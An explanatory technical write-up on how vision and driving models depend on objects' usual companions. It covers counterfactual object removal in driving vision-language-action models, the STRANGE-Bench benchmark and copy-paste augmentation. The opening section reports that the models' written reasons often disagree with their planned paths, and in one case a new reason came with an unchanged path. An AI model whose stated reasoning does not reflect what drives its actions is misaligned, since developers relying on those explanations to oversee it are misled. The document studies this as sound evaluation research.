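Some driving models take camera frames, write a reason for the next manoeuvre, and then plan a path. In October 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tested what happens when the object named in the reason disappears.

A detector found the object, a second program tracked it through the frames from each camera, and people corrected the masks. The researchers chose a removal tool by having five annotators rate sample clips from 1 to 5 for realism, removal of the object, removal of its shadows and reflections, and preservation of the rest of the scene. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, RORem 3.65 and DiffuEraser 3.40. ObjectClear can edit beyond the mask, so it can also erase a shadow or the glare of a tail light. The researchers used ObjectClear to remove 157 objects for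 a model called Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The models' new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, but their paths didn't always match those reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, the text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

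It does report a related count for unedited scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text output gave a direction of left or right in 155 scenes, and its path ended on that side in only 71 of them. The text and path matched in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo-R1, and in 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on a different dataset. Bends in the road may explain some mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right.

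A stopped truck is a good reason to steer, so these removals don't test for spurious cues. They show that a developer can't rely on a model's written reasons to identify the objects that influence its driving. The developer has to test the path directly, by removing an object that shouldn't matter and measuring how far the path moves.

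## STRANGE-Bench: objects beside partners they rarely or never appear with

Erasing objects from images shows how a model performs when an object's usual partner is missing, but not when an unusual partner is present. Real photographs are of limited use for testing this, because nearly half of all pairs of COCO categories never appear together in the 5,000 validation images. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 scenes whose object combinations range from ordinary to unheard-of, such as a giraffe beside a toaster. They also sorted COCO's photographs by how usual their combinations are, and tested a training method that pastes objects beside partners they rarely appear with.

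### Measuring how usual a pair is

The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For categories i and j, it is

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of images that contain i and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. The numerator compares how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance. The denominator keeps the result between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), and independent objects score 0.

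Suppose that 400 of 10,000 images show a kettle and 500 show a stove. If the objects appeared independently, about 20 images would show both. If 100 do, the NPMI is ln 5 / (−ln 0.01) = 1.61/4.61, or 0.35. If only two do, it is ln 0.1 / (−ln 0.0002) = −2.30/8.52, or −0.27.

The NPMI scores match people's expectations fairly well. Five people rated how often 200 pairs of objects occur in the same scene, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the scores. But NPMI depends only on labels, so it would miss the link that SPIRE found between toothbrushes and people.

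For each main object, or anchor, Gairola and colleagues ranked the possible partners by their NPMI with it in COCO's training images. They classed the top fifth as typical partners and the bottom fifth as atypical. A validation photograph counts as typical for an anchor if it shows at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, and as atypical if it shows at least one atypical partner and no typical ones. They then reduced the typical group to roughly the size of the atypical one, which left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs covering 64 anchors. Of these anchors, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs.

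### Gaps on real photographs

Each gap in the table is a model's score on typical photographs minus its score on atypical ones. Detectors also have to draw a box around each object. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Model | What it does | Score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, large network (Swin-L) | detects COCO's 80 categories | AP | 5.4 |
| Co-DINO, small network (ResNet-50) | detects COCO's 80 categories | AP | 9.5 |
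| Grounding DINO | detects objects named in words | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | classifies from features learned without labels | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | matches pictures with captions | mAP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | matches pictures with captions | mAP | 11.0 |

The scores measure different things, so the table can't rank the different types of model. The size of a gap also depends on how the photographs are divided. For one version of the small Co-DINO, the gap was 9.2 points between the top and bottom fifths of partners but 4.9 between the top and bottom tenths. More unusual partners should make the gap larger, if anything, so the result probably depends a good deal on which few hundred photographs are in each group.

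Gairola and colleagues also ranked the pairs by how often they appear together in Objects365, a larger photograph collection. With this ranking, the gaps were 0.5 to 3.9 points smaller for the models they retested, but none disappeared.

Some of the gap may come from other differences between the photographs, such as how large or how visible the anchor is. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found something similar in photographs of animals against common and unusual backgrounds. In two CLIP models, replacing the background with grey and cropping the picture to the animal barely changed gaps of about 10 and 6 points, so the background could not have been the only cause.

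### More data and larger networks

OpenCLIP has a larger gap than CLIP, even though it learned from two billion captioned pictures and CLIP from 400 million. More data therefore doesn't reliably remove a model's dependence on an object's usual partners. These results don't show that more data increases that dependence, though, because the two models learned from different collections.

The source of the training pictures may matter more than their number. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared models trained on CLIP's original collection with models trained on LAION, the source of OpenCLIP's data. For a given overall accuracy, the models trained on CLIP's collection did better on photographs with atypical backgrounds. The LAION models all followed the same trend, though their training sets ranged from 80 million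 to two billion pictures.

Gairola and colleagues used STRANGE-Bench to look at data and network size separately. The table gives the average gap over scenes with zero to four partners.

| What changed | Models | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CLIP → OpenCLIP | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| Training data | DINO → DINOv2 → DINOv3 | 19.3 → 21.5 → 23.9 |
| Network | OpenCLIP, smallest → largest | 16.5 → 11.0 |
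| Network | DINOv3, smallest → largest | 28.1 → 19.8 |

The three DINO versions also differ in how they were trained, so the second row has the same weakness as the first. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, someone would have to train the same network on increasingly large random samples of one collection.

The evidence on network size is clearer, and larger networks had smaller gaps. But part of OpenCLIP's improvement, from 16.5 to 14.7, came between two networks of about the same size, one using 32-pixel image patches and the other 16-pixel patches. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also reports that smaller patches reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, and that many large models still rely heavily on backgrounds.

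Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, traced the problem to CLIP's training data. They counted how often pairs of words appear together in the captions of 400 million LAION images, then generated images that combined an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of generated images with the rarest pairs than on the 5% with the most common pairs. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four networks trained on the same LAION images and 13.4 for the largest, so size helped only a little.

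### Generating and checking the scenes

Gairola and colleagues made each scene in STRANGE-Bench as follows:

1. A program picks an anchor and up to five partners. In a typical scene, each pair should have an NPMI of at least 0.1. In an atypical one, each pair should score −0.1 or less, or never appear together in COCO's training images.
2. A small language model usually plans where the objects go, and writes a caption that describes the arrangement.
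3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the caption up to three times, until the segmentation program SAM3 finds every requested object. SAM3's outlines supply the boxes used for scoring.
4. Grounding DINO checks for unrequested or duplicate objects, and the researchers discard any scene where it finds one.
5. SAM3 and another detector, OWLv2, repeat the search for unrequested objects. If both find one, scoring ignores that area, or the scene is dropped if the extra object would give an atypical scene familiar company.

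They then cut the typical and atypical groups to equal size for each number of partners. A separate group of 466 scenes is meant to pair the anchor with one or two objects that it never appears with in COCO's training images. But people, cars and cups appear with almost everything, so for 76 of these scenes the program had to use the anchor's rarest partners instead, and 40 of the 76 contain no never-paired objects.

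Grounding DINO is both a checker and one of the tested models. Discarding scenes where it reports extra objects probably raises its scores, although this affects both typical and atypical scenes.

Atypical partners lowered scores more as their number grew. For a DINOv3 model with standard training on COCO, F1 fell from 92.0 for objects alone against an unusual background to 48.0 for scenes with four atypical partners. With typical surroundings, it fell only from 91.3 to 88.6. The small Co-DINO model fell from 87.9 to 77.3 AP in atypical scenes. LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model, listed the objects in each image instead of answering yes-or-no questions, as models do in SpurLens. The gaps between LLaVA-OneVision's scores in typical and atypical scenes were smaller and didn't grow with the number of partners.

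A lower AP doesn't show whether a detector missed an object completely or found it with less confidence. *ContextShift* (2026), another benchmark that changes an object's surroundings, separates these two failures.

### Can people recognise the objects?

The generator might draw objects badly when it places them beside unusual partners. To check this, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes with an object alone in a natural setting and 100 from the never-paired group, and asked them to list everything they could identify. People named the anchor in 98.3% of the first set and 97.3% of the second, a drop of 1.0 point. The ordinary DINOv3 model's score fell by 31.0 points, from 98.0% to 67.0%.

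With 100 scenes in each set, the standard error of the model's drop is about five points, so chance can't explain it. People recognised nearly all the drawings, so unrecognisable drawings can't explain it either, though subtler flaws that people overlook could still affect a network. The model also had to give the anchor a score of at least 0.5, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the misses.

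The raters saw an earlier version of the benchmark, which had one drawing per scene and fewer checks. The stricter checks in the final version should make its objects at least as easy to recognise.

### Pasting objects beside unlikely partners

Copy-paste augmentation cuts objects out of images, pastes them into training photographs and adds their labels. Simple Copy-Paste takes objects from other photographs, while X-Paste also uses objects drawn by an image generator. Neither favours unusual combinations. Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS) does, by taking the largest object in a photograph as the anchor a and pasting an object of category j with probability

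P(j | a) ∝ π(j) exp(β A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

The method sets A to 1 for pairs that never appear together. In these experiments π is the same for every category, and β, which controls how strongly the method favours unusual partners, is 3.5. With β = 0, the method would choose categories evenly.

In the kettle example, the stove with an NPMI of 0.35 gets a weight of exp(3.5 × 0.325), or about 3.1. A partner with an NPMI of −0.27 gets 9.2, and one that never appears with a kettle gets 33.1. The method would therefore paste the never-seen partner about ten times as often as the stove, but it would still sometimes paste the stove.

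Unlike SPIRE, AAS shifts all the combinations at once, without testing which ones the model relies on or aiming for exact balance.

In the full method, Gairola and colleagues also added 7,805 generated scenes with unusual pairs for the second half of DINOv3's training. They then averaged the resulting weights with those of a model that had continued with ordinary pasting. The table gives F1 on COCO and on STRANGE-Bench's never-paired scenes. It includes MixUp, which blends whole training images and their labels, for comparison.

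| DINOv3 training | COCO, typical | COCO, atypical | COCO gap | Never-paired scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 62.6 |
| MixUp | 79.6 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 69.9 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 86.5 |
| Simple Copy-Paste with AAS | 79.0 | 75.0 | 4.0 | 89.5 |
| X-Paste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 95.0 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 96.1 |

### How much does the sampling rule add?

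X-Paste alone reduced the COCO gap from 5.5 to 4.1 points and raised the score on never-paired scenes from 62.6 to 95.0. Adding AAS brought these to 3.9 and 96.1, so ordinary pasting accounts for most of the improvement. Averaged over four runs, AAS made no measurable difference to the COCO gap (4.2 points without it, 4.1 with it). It raised the never-paired score from 95.1 to 96.1, a small gain but larger than the variation between runs.

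Even that gain could come from the generated scenes or the averaged weights. A smaller experiment used only the sampling rule, training a simple classifier on DINOv3's fixed features. The score on never-paired scenes rose from 67.9 to 70.1, while the COCO gap stayed at 5.9. The rule may help somewhat on synthetic scenes, but each version was run only once.

AAS lowered the small Co-DINO detector's COCO gap from 9.0 to 8.8 when added to X-Paste, but raised the Grounding DINO detector's gap from 5.6 to 6.0.

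Pasting objects worked better than removing them, which was the 2018 inpainting study's approach. Gairola and colleagues inpainted away one category in each training photograph that contained exactly two. In DINOv3, this widened the COCO gap from 4.8 to 5.2 points and lowered the never-paired score from 67.2 to 65.8. They attribute this to removal teaching a network to recognise objects alone, which doesn't prepare it for objects beside unfamiliar partners. The comparison is again based on single runs, and the removals didn't target partners that the model was known to rely on.

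### Training scenes from the benchmark's own generator

None of the extra training scenes are in STRANGE-Bench, but they come from the same generator, so AAS might help mainly because the network gets used to that generator's images. To test this, Gairola and colleagues limited the extra scenes to 40 of the 80 categories, then tested on the 3,234 benchmark scenes made up entirely of the other 40. AAS still raised DINOv3's never-paired score from 95.2 to 96.0, averaged over four runs, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen those categories in generated training scenes.

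They also redrew some scenes with a smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and tested the detectors on them. Adding AAS to X-Paste raised AP on the never-paired scenes from 88.0 to 89.2 for Co-DINO and from 93.8 to 95.0 for Grounding DINO. However, the two generators belong to the same family, and the smaller one had also generated objects for X-Paste, so a generator from another family would be a stricter test.

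The same concern applies to X-Paste's large gain over ordinary training. Simple Copy-Paste, which uses only objects from real photographs, reached 86.5 on the never-paired scenes, so most of the gain doesn't require generated objects. Familiarity with generated pictures could explain some of the remaining gain, from 86.5 to X-Paste's 95.0, but so could the greater variety of pasted objects.

### From synthetic scenes to photographs

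On STRANGE-Bench, X-Paste with AAS changed DINOv3's average gap from 22.2 points to −0.8, so the model did slightly better on objects beside atypical partners than beside typical ones. On COCO photographs, most of the gap remained. One reason is that STRANGE-Bench's synthetic scenes are more extreme. Between 39% and 64% of the anchor-partner pairs in its atypical groups never appear together in COCO's training images, whereas every atypical partner used for the photographs appears with its anchor at least once. Pasted images may also resemble the synthetic scenes more than they resemble photographs, since both combine separate objects without much regard for the setting.

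MixUp also shows that results on the two tests are only weakly related. It narrowed the COCO gap almost as much as X-Paste, but its never-paired score was 25 points lower than X-Paste's. Qu and Xie found that the benefit of pasting doesn't always carry over, even between artificial tests. Training CLIP on photographs with small pasted objects cut its gap on similar edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but made little difference on their fully generated images.

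Gairola and colleagues also tested the COCO-trained models on photographs from another collection, Objects365, after matching its categories to COCO's. They did no further training. The table gives DINOv3's F1 for objects beside typical and atypical partners, as defined by Objects365's own statistics.

| DINOv3 training | Typical | Atypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.1 | 32.2 | 7.9 |
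| Simple Copy-Paste | 41.2 | 33.7 | 7.5 |
| Simple Copy-Paste with AAS | 41.0 | 33.6 | 7.4 |
| X-Paste | 40.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 40.0 | 32.3 | 7.7 |

X-Paste with AAS, the best method on STRANGE-Bench, did no better here than ordinary training. Simple Copy-Paste raised both scores slightly, and AAS added nothing to it. Co-DINO scored best with Simple Copy-Paste and AAS, but this too was only a small improvement over ordinary training, from 31.4 to 32.1 AP on atypical photographs. Grounding DINO had already been trained on a mix of datasets and did best on Objects365 in its released form. Further training on COCO lowered its scores by 0.9 to 2.0 points, regardless of the pasting method.
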